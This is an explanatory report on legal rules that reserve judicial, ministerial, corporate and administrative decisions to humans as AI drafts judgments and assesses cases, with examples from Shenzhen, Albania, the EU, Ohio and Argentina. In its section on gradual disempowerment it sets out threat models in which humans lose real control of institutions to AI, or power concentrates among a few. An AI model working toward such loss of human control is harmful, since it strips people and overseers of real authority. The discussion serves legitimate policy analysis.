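# Laws that reserve public offices and final decisions to humans when AI can do the work

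## What human-only rules are and what they are meant to protect

A human-only rule is a legal rule that allows only a human being to hold an office or make a given decision. Such rules apply to judges, jurors, legislators and voters, and to members of licensed professions such as medicine. Sometimes a statute states the requirement outright, but often its drafters just assumed it. For most of legal history these rules had no downside, because only people could do the work. AI systems can now do much of it, and a human can hold the office or sign the decision while software produces most of what goes into it.

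Judges in Shenzhen, a city of some 17 million people in southern China, already use AI to help draft judgments. In 2024 the city's Intermediate People's Court built a system on large language models, the kind of AI that produces text. The software analyses the facts of a case, identifies the key issues, finds precedents and writes reasoning for the judgment, according to Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*. Preparing a document now takes less than five minutes instead of an hour. The judge reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs. Within months of the launch, the city's courts had used the system in 95 percent of their civil, commercial and administrative cases.

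Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that Shenzhen judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, and that courts in dozens of other Chinese cities are to adopt the AI system. A judge who works 250 eight-hour days a year would have about two hours and 40 minutes for each case at the 2025 caseload, including the hearing, compared with about four hours at the 2024 caseload.

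Chinese court rules formally leave the ruling to the judge. The Supreme People's Court laid down a "principle of assistive trials" in December 2022, and its president, Zhang Jun, stressed again in March 2026 that AI must keep to an assistive role, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026). Guidelines that the Shenzhen court issued jointly with the research institute SRIBD and a Tsinghua University institute also confine AI to an auxiliary role. Zhao Juhua, the president of the Shenzhen court, told reporters that "judicial responsibility rests with the human judge."

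Requiring a human judge ensures that a human signs the ruling, but whether a human also decided the case depends on how the judge worked. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a regular order of work in the Shenzhen court: the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. A judge who works this way has decided the case, but a tired judge who asks for the draft before forming a view and finds it persuasive may not have, even though both sign the same kind of document.

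Outside China, the Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing Learned Hand, a tool that combines general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to draft orders and research memos, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. The court says it tests the tool only on motions its judges have already decided. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, August 2026) urges the judiciary to run its own secure environment for trying out the most advanced models. Errors remain a concern, and a New York state senator, Michelle Hinchey, has introduced a bill to bar judges from using fabricated legal authority in their opinions, according to the Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026).

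### The basic terms

An office rule governs who may hold a position. One example is a company statute that allows only natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies or other legal persons, to be directors. Such a rule leaves open who does the office-holder's work. A decision rule governs a particular act, as when a regulation requires a human official to approve every refusal of a disability benefit. Unless the drafters add more, it leaves open how the official decides whether to approve.

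Formal authority is the legal right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what is decided. Economists have modelled how one person can hold the first while another holds the second. If a minister signs every regulation her department sends up and never changes a line, she has formal authority over the regulations, but her officials have most of the real authority. Rubber-stamping means approving a proposal without examining it independently, as when a manager signs forty expense claims in a minute without opening any of them.

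The minister may be doing more than rubber-stamping, since she may have set the policy, know her officials' work well and be ready to dismiss them if they stray. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, similarly treats an individual's deference to an AI as disempowering only when it has certain effects, such as a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that are not the person's own. A judge who accepts nine drafts out of ten may be careless, but the drafts may also be good.

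### The gradual disempowerment argument

People across a whole society could also keep formal authority after losing real authority. Jan Kulveit and colleagues made the best-known case for this in their January 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*. The term means that humans lose influence over institutions as AI replaces their work step by step, without a sudden takeover. This doesn't require any AI to seek power, unlike most accounts of AI catastrophe, in which machines outmanoeuvre people or turn on them together.

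The argument for human-only rules starts with why institutions serve people. Voting and consumer choice are the visible reasons, but an older one is that institutions cannot run without people. A state needs workers to tax, clerks and soldiers to carry out its orders, and a population that broadly goes along. This restrains even rulers who hold no elections, because a government that treats its people badly enough loses revenue or finds that its soldiers refuse to fire.

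AI then offers a more competitive substitute for people in almost every role, including decision-making. Ministries and companies each have reason to replace people, because those that hold back fall behind those that don't. Together, these choices can have an effect that nobody intended. A state that gets its revenue from AI-run firms and uses machines for administration and policing no longer needs its citizens' work and needs less of their consent, so it has less incentive to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues point to a partial precedent in rentier states, which live off oil or similar income and need little from their populations.

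The last step concerns votes and offices, which can survive in law after losing what gave them force. Politicians still pass the statutes, but they turn to AI systems for advice on what to pass and how to word it, and "much of the implementation of the law might come from AI systems." People come to look like a bottleneck or a security risk in government. Losses in one domain also make losses in the others harder to repair, because citizens without economic power have less political power, and a culture produced largely by machines may lead them not to mind. At the end of the process, people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes."

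Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives that the risk is substantial, but they do not show that any particular state will stop serving its citizens, or how much work AI must take over before elections cease to matter. They recommend limits on AI's influence, and human-only rules are one such limit, but whether these limits would hold under the competition they describe remains open. A commenter on the forum version of the paper wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, which is a partly fair criticism. The evidence from rentier states is also mixed. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can outlast the state's dependence on its citizens, which helped create them.

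Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, raises a more basic objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he called very rough notes. He argues that if AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what the people they work for want, the people with formal power over the state would probably keep it. There are perhaps a few dozen such people in the leading countries and AI companies. Truthful and extremely capable advisers would warn them if they were losing control, and they would have strong reasons to coordinate before that happened. Most other people might well lose their influence, but power would then be concentrated among a few humans rather than lost by all of them. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

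The objection depends on formal power continuing to bring real power. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, questioned this in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He gave the example of monarchy, in which a king who in theory owned everything and held absolute power ended up as a figurehead with little freedom to act. The example is imperfect, because English kings lost their powers after a civil war, an execution and a deposition rather than through quiet drift. But it does show that a title can outlast the power it once carried.

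Human-only rules work poorly on either account. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people hold the offices but decide very little. If Davidson is right, the people in the highest offices decide a great deal and nearly everyone else decides nothing, without anyone breaking a human-only rule. Davidson adds that handing decisions to aligned AI might be an improvement, because people are often selfish or incompetent. Defenders of a rule that keeps a decision with the worse decider therefore need to be able to say what benefit justifies the worse decisions.

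### Four purposes and their tests

Human-only rules serve at least four purposes: to ensure that someone can be held responsible, to win acceptance from the people affected, to keep a point at which a human can refuse, and to preserve a lasting share of power for people. A rule can achieve one purpose and fail at another, so each purpose needs its own test.

A human-only rule protects responsibility if people harmed by a bad decision can find a named human who had the authority to decide otherwise, must answer for the decision, and cannot pass the blame to the machine. Requiring a judge's signature does this well, even if the judge hasn't read the AI's draft, because signing it unread adds to the fault. Lord Justice Birss of the Court of Appeal in London, who uses AI to check his own judgments, called it "obviously ridiculous" that a judge might cite a non-existent case and then blame the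 software, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*. The US Senate has investigated federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey who drafted decisions with generative AI and let serious factual errors through, and it could identify which judges were responsible. But when judges have too many cases to check the drafts, the blame falls on someone who had little chance of preventing the error, and it will do less to prevent the next one.

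A human-only rule passes the acceptance test if the people bound by a decision, including those who lost, accept it as legitimate while knowing how the institution reached it. If they don't know, their acceptance may last only until they find out. The Los Angeles and Riverside courts in California require disclosure only when AI has written a document entirely, LAist reports, so a ruling that AI drafted and a judge lightly edited can be issued without disclosure. Not everyone necessarily prefers a human judge. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) cites a survey in which Black participants rated AI-assisted judging notably higher for legitimacy and procedural justice than White and Hispanic participants did, perhaps because some of them regard it as a check on biased judges. The acceptance test depends only on public attitudes, which are just one part of the dispute over whether litigants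 have a right to a human judge.

A human can refuse only if they have time to review the decision, enough information to see a reason to refuse, and the power to make the refusal stick. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. By that definition, someone who was always going to approve a decision does not control it by approving it. How often people refuse is weak evidence of control by itself, for the same reason as in the example of the judge with the good drafts.

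It matters whether the judge decides before or after the AI produces a draft. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has made up his mind. One Los Angeles judge fears that if the tool produces a tentative decision first, the court will "get stuck to that initial analysis." Deciding first is not a complete safeguard. Rodriguez also has AI prepare the chronology of events that he reads before a hearing. In Shenzhen, Newsgd recounts, software flagged inconsistencies in a loan agreement during a trial, which prompted further questions from the judge. The help was useful, and the dispute ended in a single hearing, but the software also influenced the judge's view of the case before any draft existed.

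The last purpose, a lasting share of power for people, concerns whole institutions over many years. It is met if people, and not just a few office-holders, can still change what the institution does and take back the work they have handed over. Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. Each Shenzhen judge may control her own cases while the judges as a group lose control over how the law develops, because one system supplies the reasoning in nearly all the cases. The influence they lose can go to other people. The Shenzhen software follows the Supreme People's Court's templates and draws on its database, so the people who maintain the templates and database gain a say in more than 700,000 cases a year. That is closer to Davidson's concentration of power than to everyone losing power.

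Such a loss may or may not be permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people lose influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. A court whose judges wrote their own opinions until recently could go back to doing so next year. If it waits until its judges have only ever edited AI drafts, it may still have the legal right to go back but not the ability. Throughout this change, a human judge would sign every ruling, and litigants with a complaint would know which judge was responsible.

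## How human-only rules are written

A judge who signs an AI draft without reading it still complies with a rule that requires only that the judge be human. Whether a rule requires more than a signature depends on its wording, which specifies up to five things: whom the rule covers, which act it governs, how much a human must be involved, what the AI may still do, and what happens if someone breaks the rule.

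One provision of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has all five. It covers organisations that use AI to identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Before the organisation acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each verify it separately. The software may still search the crowd and propose the match. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where the double check would be disproportionate, so some of the most likely users may not have to do it.

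Few other rules are as complete.

### Offices

Constitutions rarely state that an office-holder must be human. The US Constitution requires members of the House of Representatives to be at least 25 years old, citizens for seven years and inhabitants of the state they represent. It sets no qualifications for federal judges, who need only take an oath and who hold office "during good Behaviour." A non-human could meet some of these conditions individually. A corporation can be more than 25 years old, and federal courts treat it as a citizen of a state when they decide whether they may hear its case. But the conditions together make sense only for people, so nobody thinks a corporation could be elected to Congress.

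Albania's constitution similarly lets anyone eligible for parliament become a minister, and only adult citizens are eligible. New ministers also swear "upon my honor" with a hand on the constitution, according to the Albanian Government. Rules like these would probably stop a machine from openly taking a seat.

Some US states have gone further and denied AI legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Both people and corporations have this capacity. Legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to do this since 2022, and four states have enacted them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

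Two of the four laws prohibit AI personhood, and the other two only define the word "person." Idaho's 2022 law bars the grant of personhood to AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects, and preserves the status of existing corporations (Justia, *Personhood Status*, 2023). Utah's 2024 law forbids courts, legislative bodies and rule-making agencies to grant or recognise personhood in AI, plants, weather and "astronomical objects," among other things. North Dakota's 2023 law defines "person" only for interpreting the state's code. The bill began as a prohibition that covered even corporations, but legislators amended it (Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026). Tennessee's, which became law in April 2026, is also a definition. It passed the House by 93 votes to 2 and the Senate by 26 to 6 (FastDemocracy, 2025). AI Frontiers counts all four laws as bans, but the two definitions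 would not prevent a later statute from expressly giving AI a particular right.

More such laws may follow. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. But by June its sponsor was hoping to bring back "new versions" of his ideas, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports. A Kentucky legislator announced a bill in September.

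One motive for the laws denying AI systems legal personhood was fear of machines in office. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traces North Dakota's law to worries that digital systems would replace human government. The sponsors of Tennessee's bill cited AI chief executives and AI candidates on ballots, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The laws affect offices only indirectly, by excluding AI systems from posts that a statute opens to any "person." No state recognised AI systems as persons before these laws, so their main effect, as AI Frontiers notes, is to prevent judges from doing so.

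The laws also leave open whether software may run a corporation, which is already a legal person. An AI system cannot own a warehouse in Idaho, but it could choose every purchase for a company that owns one. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), which comes from the opposite side of the personhood debate, treats "machine corporations" as a danger in their own right and recommends control by natural persons, among other measures.

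### Ohio's House Bill 469

Ohio's proposal addresses who may run a company. Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced the bill, Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, in September 2025, and it has 12 short sections. Its definition of AI covers any software that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions, including learning or problem solving," whether it works from data or from fixed rules, so a chess program from the 1980s would qualify. The bill declares all such systems non-sentient and denies them personhood, marriage and property. It gives any assets a system generates to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation," although a different person could be responsible for each.

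Section 1357.04 bars AI systems from being appointed or serving as an officer, director or manager, or in a "similar role," within any corporation, partnership or other legal entity, and any purported appointment "is void and has no legal effect." An attorney at the state's Legislative Service Commission summarises this as a ban on leadership positions in business entities (Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*), so the section apparently doesn't apply to judges or mayors.

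How much the section covers inside a company depends on the word "serve." Read broadly, software that assigns shifts and disciplines warehouse staff serves as a manager whatever its title, and many employers would be in breach. The narrow reading covers only formal appointments, so a human director may follow the software's advice in every vote. The penalty fits the narrow reading better, because a court can void an appointment, and software that was never formally appointed has no appointment to void.

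An advantage of voiding the appointment is that nobody has to prove harm first. However, the bill does not specify what happens to contracts that an AI "manager" made before anyone objected, including those under which a supplier has already delivered goods.

Most of the remaining sections concern responsibility. Owners or users answer for harm that a system causes, developers answer for defects, and the system itself cannot bear liability. Calling a system "aligned" is no excuse. Further sections limit when a parent company is liable and require prompt reports of serious incidents. Owners must also keep "proper oversight and control measures" over systems that could affect welfare, property or safety. That is the closest the bill comes to telling a human how to supervise a machine, and it leaves "proper" undefined. (Strohacker also notes that the drafters defined "emergent properties" and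 then never used the term.)

In late November 2026 the bill was still in a House committee and had not had a floor vote, according to the Ohio General Assembly's status page, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, expected the legislature to pass no AI rules before its December deadline. If the two-year session ends without a vote, a sponsor will have to introduce the bill again.

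### Titles without legal powers

A government can give an AI system an official title without breaking a rule that reserves the office for humans, as long as a human keeps the legal power. Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, did this in September 2025 when he presented a "minister" called Diella. Diella had started that January as a virtual assistant on the government's e-Albania website, and its new task was to assess bids for public contracts and keep corruption out, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*.

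Diella's legal basis is Article 2 of a decree in which President Bajram Begaj made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence 'Diella'," according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. The later decree that appointed Albania's 16 ministers does not mention Diella. The German broadcaster DW concluded that Rama controlled an entity with no legal existence.

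Thirty-nine opposition deputies challenged the decrees, arguing that the government had created a ministerial structure and powers with no basis in law. The Constitutional Court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. It held that AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). That principle helps explain why the deputies lost. Since the provisions had no legal effect of their own, the court had nothing to annul, and it found no office-holder whose eligibility it could review. It also found that the deputies lacked standing. In its full reasons, which followed on 9 November, the court treated Diella as an AI platform and not an official, according to 24 Orë's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026). It also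 held that the decrees created no new ministry, as Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports.

So the decrees remain in force and Diella keeps its title. Any real authority it has comes from its assessments of bids. If procurement officials simply adopt those assessments, Diella in effect chooses the winners, regardless of the court's ruling on the decrees.

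In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. The country's constitution requires ministers to be citizens and the cabinet to pass resolutions by a majority of its members. The appointment did not require changing either rule, because an adviser needs neither citizenship nor a vote.

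In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as an independent member with a vote. This appears to conflict with the country's law on joint-stock companies, which reserves board seats for natural persons. The apparent conflict would matter only if SKAI's vote decided a resolution and someone wanted to overturn it. The government is the fund's sole shareholder, so a challenge is unlikely.

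### Decisions

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a human a "gate" if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and a "switch" if the process runs by default but the human can stop or change it. If the staff of a benefits agency all went home for a week, the agency would refuse nobody until they returned if they were gates, but would keep refusing people if they were switches. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine," so a gate guarantees that someone acted, but not that they thought about the decision.

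Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is widely read as requiring a human to take part in certain decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as when a bank's website refuses a loan. Because of the word "solely", the article does not apply if a human plays a real part in the decision, however much the software influenced the result. European data protection authorities have warned that token human involvement is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

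Article 22 has exceptions that let an organisation decide by machine alone if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. A human then gets involved only after the machine has decided, and only if the person asks. A breach can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, but the article doesn't declare the decision void. The UK inherited the article but has since loosened it.

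In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice addressed a way around the word "solely". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal.

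The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the bank responsible for the decision could not explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would not be responsible for a decision. The judgment changes the second of the five elements, the act that the rule governs. The score no longer falls outside Article 22 just because a bank employee clicks "refuse". It may still fall outside if the lender weighs it against other evidence, so what counts as drawing "strongly" remains open to dispute.

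California's No Robo Bosses Act, which was awaiting the governor's signature or veto in mid-September 2026, would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system would have to notify the worker and have a human "corroborate" the system's output. This second rule would cover employers who add a human to the process to avoid the ban on relying "solely" on a system, but its effect depends heavily on what counts as corroboration.

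Article 14 of the AI Act mostly requires that people be able to intervene in high-risk systems. These include tools for hiring, credit scoring and helping judges research facts and law, so a system like Shenzhen's would probably qualify. Providers must design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine even against other evidence), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 14 describes the human's abilities in more detail than Article 22 does, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each output before it takes effect, except under the special rule for identifying people at a distance. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December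 2027 at the latest for the uses mentioned above.

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, sorts systems into four impact levels according to how serious and how reversible their effects are. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at the two highest, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse. The directive covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them, so a department cannot avoid it by adding a human, as an organisation sometimes can under Article 22. But departments assess their own systems, and a department that scores a system at level two instead of level three avoids the requirement for a human decision. The directive is an internal government policy, not a statute, and a breach leads first to administrative measures inside the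 government.

### What "the final decision shall be made by a human" leaves out

Suppose a legislature applies this one sentence to disability benefit claims. The agency would probably comply even if it bought software to read each claim, score it and draft a letter, and had an official approve 200 letters in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes and 24 seconds.

The sentence requires a human to act on every claim, so the agency cannot refuse more people in a day than its officials can click through, and each refusal has someone's name attached to it. But it doesn't specify who that official must be. It could be an experienced assessor, a temporary worker in the first week of the job or an employee of the company that sold the software.

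"Final" is ambiguous too. It could mean the decision on the claim or the last decision available. Under the second reading, the software could refuse every claim, and a human would see only those that people appeal. Either reading leaves the earlier steps unregulated. The software can choose which medical records to summarise and which claims to flag as suspicious. It can also hold a claim back for more evidence until the claimant gives up, so no final decision is ever made.

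The word "made" also does not indicate how much thought the official must give. One official may read the medical file before looking at the score, while another sees only the score and the draft letter. Both occupy the same position in the process, but Baum and Laux treat their relationships with the machine as different, because the first forms a judgment independently and the second forms it through the system. The sentence does not distinguish between them. It also does not limit what the machine may do before the official clicks, so the software can recommend a refusal, write the reasons and make "approve" the default button.

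If an agency's software sends out a thousand refusals overnight with no official logged on, the agency has clearly broken the rule. But the legislature has not specified whether those refusals are void, whether the claimants get paid in the meantime, or whether anyone owes a penalty. The claimants may never find out that no official was involved, because the letters look the same as those an official approved.

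## How courts decide whether the office-holder really decided

People who suspect that an official never looked at their case have to prove it. Courts heard such complaints long before AI, when people suspected that a subordinate had made the decision. The outcome usually depends on whether the law required the office-holder to decide in person, and on what evidence the court will consider about how the decision was made.

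### The Morgan cases

In April 1930 the US Department of Agriculture opened an inquiry into the fees that market agencies charged for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. An examiner took the testimony and an acting secretary heard the oral argument. In June 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture signed an order that capped the fees. The agencies brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that the Secretary had not heard or read any of the evidence, had not considered their briefs, and knew about the case only from talking to his staff. The trial court struck out these allegations, so the government did not have to answer them.

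In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed market agencies to try to prove that the Secretary of Agriculture had issued an order without personally considering the evidence and arguments. The statute required a "full hearing", and Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." The Secretary had stated in the order that he had carefully considered the entire record, but the justices refused to treat this as conclusive, because an official could then satisfy the statute "by mere assertion." Staff could still take, sift and analyse the evidence, but the order would be invalid if an assistant had considered the evidence and arguments and the Secretary had not. If the Secretary could delegate the task at all, the Court added, the assistant would have to make the order as well as hold the hearing.

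The Secretary then testified that he had read parts of the bulky record to get the gist, and had taken the briefs and a transcript of the oral argument home to read. He had also accepted, with a few changes to the rates, findings drafted by the same part of the department that had argued the case against the agencies. In the second *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Supreme Court struck down the order because the agencies had never had a fair chance to answer the government's claims. It did not object to how little of the record he had read, and held that courts should not "probe the mental processes of the Secretary" if he had given the required hearing.

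The dispute came back again after the Secretary issued a new order in 1939, with more than half a million dollars in fees at stake. The agencies' lawyers questioned him in court about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary should never have faced this questioning. He reasoned that questioning a judge this way "would be destructive of judicial responsibility" and that administrators deserved the same protection.

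The 1936 rule survived, but people trying to enforce it could usually no longer question their best witness, the official who made the decision. In 1971 the Supreme Court confirmed that courts could question officials who had made formal findings only after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior." To show that, a challenger usually needs to know already what happened inside the office.

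### Decisions in a minister's name

English law instead starts from the assumption that ministers can act through their officials. During the Second World War, an official at the Ministry of Works requisitioned a factory belonging to a company called Carltona. The company objected that the law gave this power to the minister, the First Commissioner of Works, not to a civil servant. The textbook chapter *The grounds of challenge* recounts that the Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 1943 because ministers have too many functions to exercise them all personally. Lord Greene's judgment treated the official's decision as the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for it, including for leaving a serious matter to someone too junior.

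Some statutes still require the minister to decide personally. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the two 1975 convictions of Gerry Adams, the former Sinn Féin leader, for trying to escape from internment. A junior minister had signed the order for his detention, and the court held that the Secretary of State had to consider it himself. The evidence that he hadn't came from a 1974 government legal opinion that became public only decades later.

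The Carltona principle doesn't obviously extend to software. It depends on responsible officials whom the minister can choose, instruct and remove, and a program is not an official. Legislatures can provide for automated decisions by statute. Australia's Migration Act, for example, lets the minister arrange for a computer program to make certain decisions and treats them as the minister's own.

No such provision applied to an Australian taxpayer called Pintarich. In December 2014 a tax officer entered details into a computer system, which produced a letter from a template. According to the letter, Pintarich could clear his debt, including interest, by paying about A$839,000 by the end of January. He paid, but the tax office later claimed more interest. It argued that the officer had never decided to waive the interest and had not seen the letter before it went out.

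In 2018 the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office, two to one. The majority held that a decision needs a mental process that reaches a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but it did not express any such conclusion, so Pintarich had no decision to rely on. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation, and that people should be able to rely on what a government office sends them.

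The requirement of a human mind hurt the citizen here because it let the agency disown its own letter. The lack of a mental process was also unusually easy to prove, since the agency had the evidence and a strong reason to produce it. Someone whose benefit claim was refused by a computer could try the same argument, but the agency would then have a strong reason to maintain that an official had considered the claim. Even if the claimant won, she would not get the benefit, because her claim would still be undecided.

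### The presidential autopen

An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature with a real pen. US presidents have used autopens for decades, mostly for letters. It is less clear whether a president can use one to perform an act that the Constitution assigns to the president personally, such as signing a bill into law.

In July 2005 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that a president can sign a bill by having a subordinate affix his signature, for example with an autopen. Its lawyers relied on an old common-law rule that a signature is yours if someone else makes it at your direction. They added that the president could not delegate the decision to approve the bill. Barack Obama first signed a bill with an autopen in May 2011, when he was in France and parts of the Patriot Act were about to expire.

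Since 2025 the dispute has been about whether Joe Biden made the decisions in documents signed with his autopen, especially the pardons and commutations near the end of his term. Donald Trump declared pardons void in March 2025, ordered an investigation in June, and in December announced that every document signed with Biden's autopen was void. In October 2025 the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee took the narrower position that autopen actions were void unless a written approval from the time could be traced to Biden's own consent.

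Biden told the *New York Times* in July 2025 that he had made every clemency decision himself. For large groups of prisoners, however, he had approved the criteria rather than each name. Officials made small changes to the lists as new information arrived, and aides ran the final version through the autopen without going back to him. Under the Carltona principle this would be ordinary government. It is less clear whether the pardon power allows it, because the Constitution gives that power to the president alone.

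The law gives Trump's broadest claim little support. The 2005 opinion allows machine signatures at the president's direction, and it guides the executive branch unless the Justice Department withdraws it. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that clemency need not be in writing. It still ruled against the prisoner, who said Trump had commuted his sentence in a phone call, because the evidence did not show that Trump had done so. By the end of 2025 no court had struck down a pardon because an autopen signed it. A court could face the question directly if prosecutors charged someone Biden had pardoned and the defendant relied on the pardon. The court would then have to decide how much proof it could demand that Biden himself had made the decision, and the signature would prove very little.

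### A chatbot's phrase in a criminal judgment

In November 2023 someone broke a window of a flat in Esquel, a town in the Argentine province of Chubut, and took 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. In June 2025 a judge sitting alone convicted a man of the robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The case against him relied heavily on footage from nearby security cameras and an expert's comparison of the footage with the defendant and his car. The defence challenged both, and the judge rejected its objections in section IV of his ruling.

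In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), before the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, the defence appealed a conviction without raising the use of AI. But the appeal judges found a stray line just above section IV of the ruling: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste." On 15 October 2025, all three voted to annul the conviction and order a new trial before a different judge.

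In April 2025, Chubut's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia, adopted a protocol that allowed judges to use chatbots, *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa*. Judges may use AI to draft and summarise, but a trained professional must review every output and nobody may delegate a decision to the software. The protocol contains no express duty to disclose the use of AI, but two of the appeal judges inferred one from its principles.

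The appeal judges were most troubled that they could not tell what the trial judge had asked the chatbot to do. Martín Zacchino wrote that the trial judge might have written the reasoning himself and had the chatbot tidy it up, or might have entered the facts and let the chatbot work out the legal answer. The word "re-edited" implies an earlier version but not who wrote it, and nobody could trace the sources because the citations were gone. Zacchino also noticed that section IV described the footage as played at the trial, although the prosecution had never played it. Hernán Dal Verme wondered whether the chatbot had information about the defendant's earlier conviction for property crime, and whether this had biased its answer.

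Some evidence favoured the judge. He had announced his verdict orally before issuing the written reasons, and said then that he accepted the disputed evidence. So he may have made up his mind first and used the chatbot to write up his decision, much as Liu and Li describe judges doing in Shenzhen. Dal Verme checked the record of the oral verdict for reasons that could save the judgment, but found only the conclusion.

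Carina Estefanía, the third judge, pointed out that the appeal court would never have discovered the use of AI without the stray line. A slightly more careful judge would have deleted the line, and the court would have reviewed the same ruling on its merits.

Prosecutors took the annulment to the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, which reversed it on 13 March 2026 in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. Under the province's criminal procedure code, a court can annul a judgment only if an irregularity substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. The protocol binds judges, but breaching it is not in itself a ground for annulment. The appeal judges' inability to reconstruct how the ruling came about also did not prove that software had replaced the judge's own judgment.

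The court also rejected the kind of inquiry the appeal judges had attempted. A judge's deliberation is secret, and judges need not account for the materials they used or discarded, because having to do so would threaten their independence. For this purpose the court treated AI tools like legal scholarship, precedents and academic exchanges. The appeal judges should have accepted that the reasons belonged to the judge who signed them, and reviewed whether those reasons were rational, sufficient and consistent.

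This left open whether the conviction was sound. The case went back to the appeal court, where new members were to decide the defence's original complaints.

The high court also said that human control over AI must be "real, critical" and come before the judgment. But its ruling prevents a defendant from checking this on appeal by asking how the judge worked. Even if the sentence stands, a judge who broke the protocol could be disciplined, because the high court supervises the province's judges and the appeal judges had sent it the file for that purpose.

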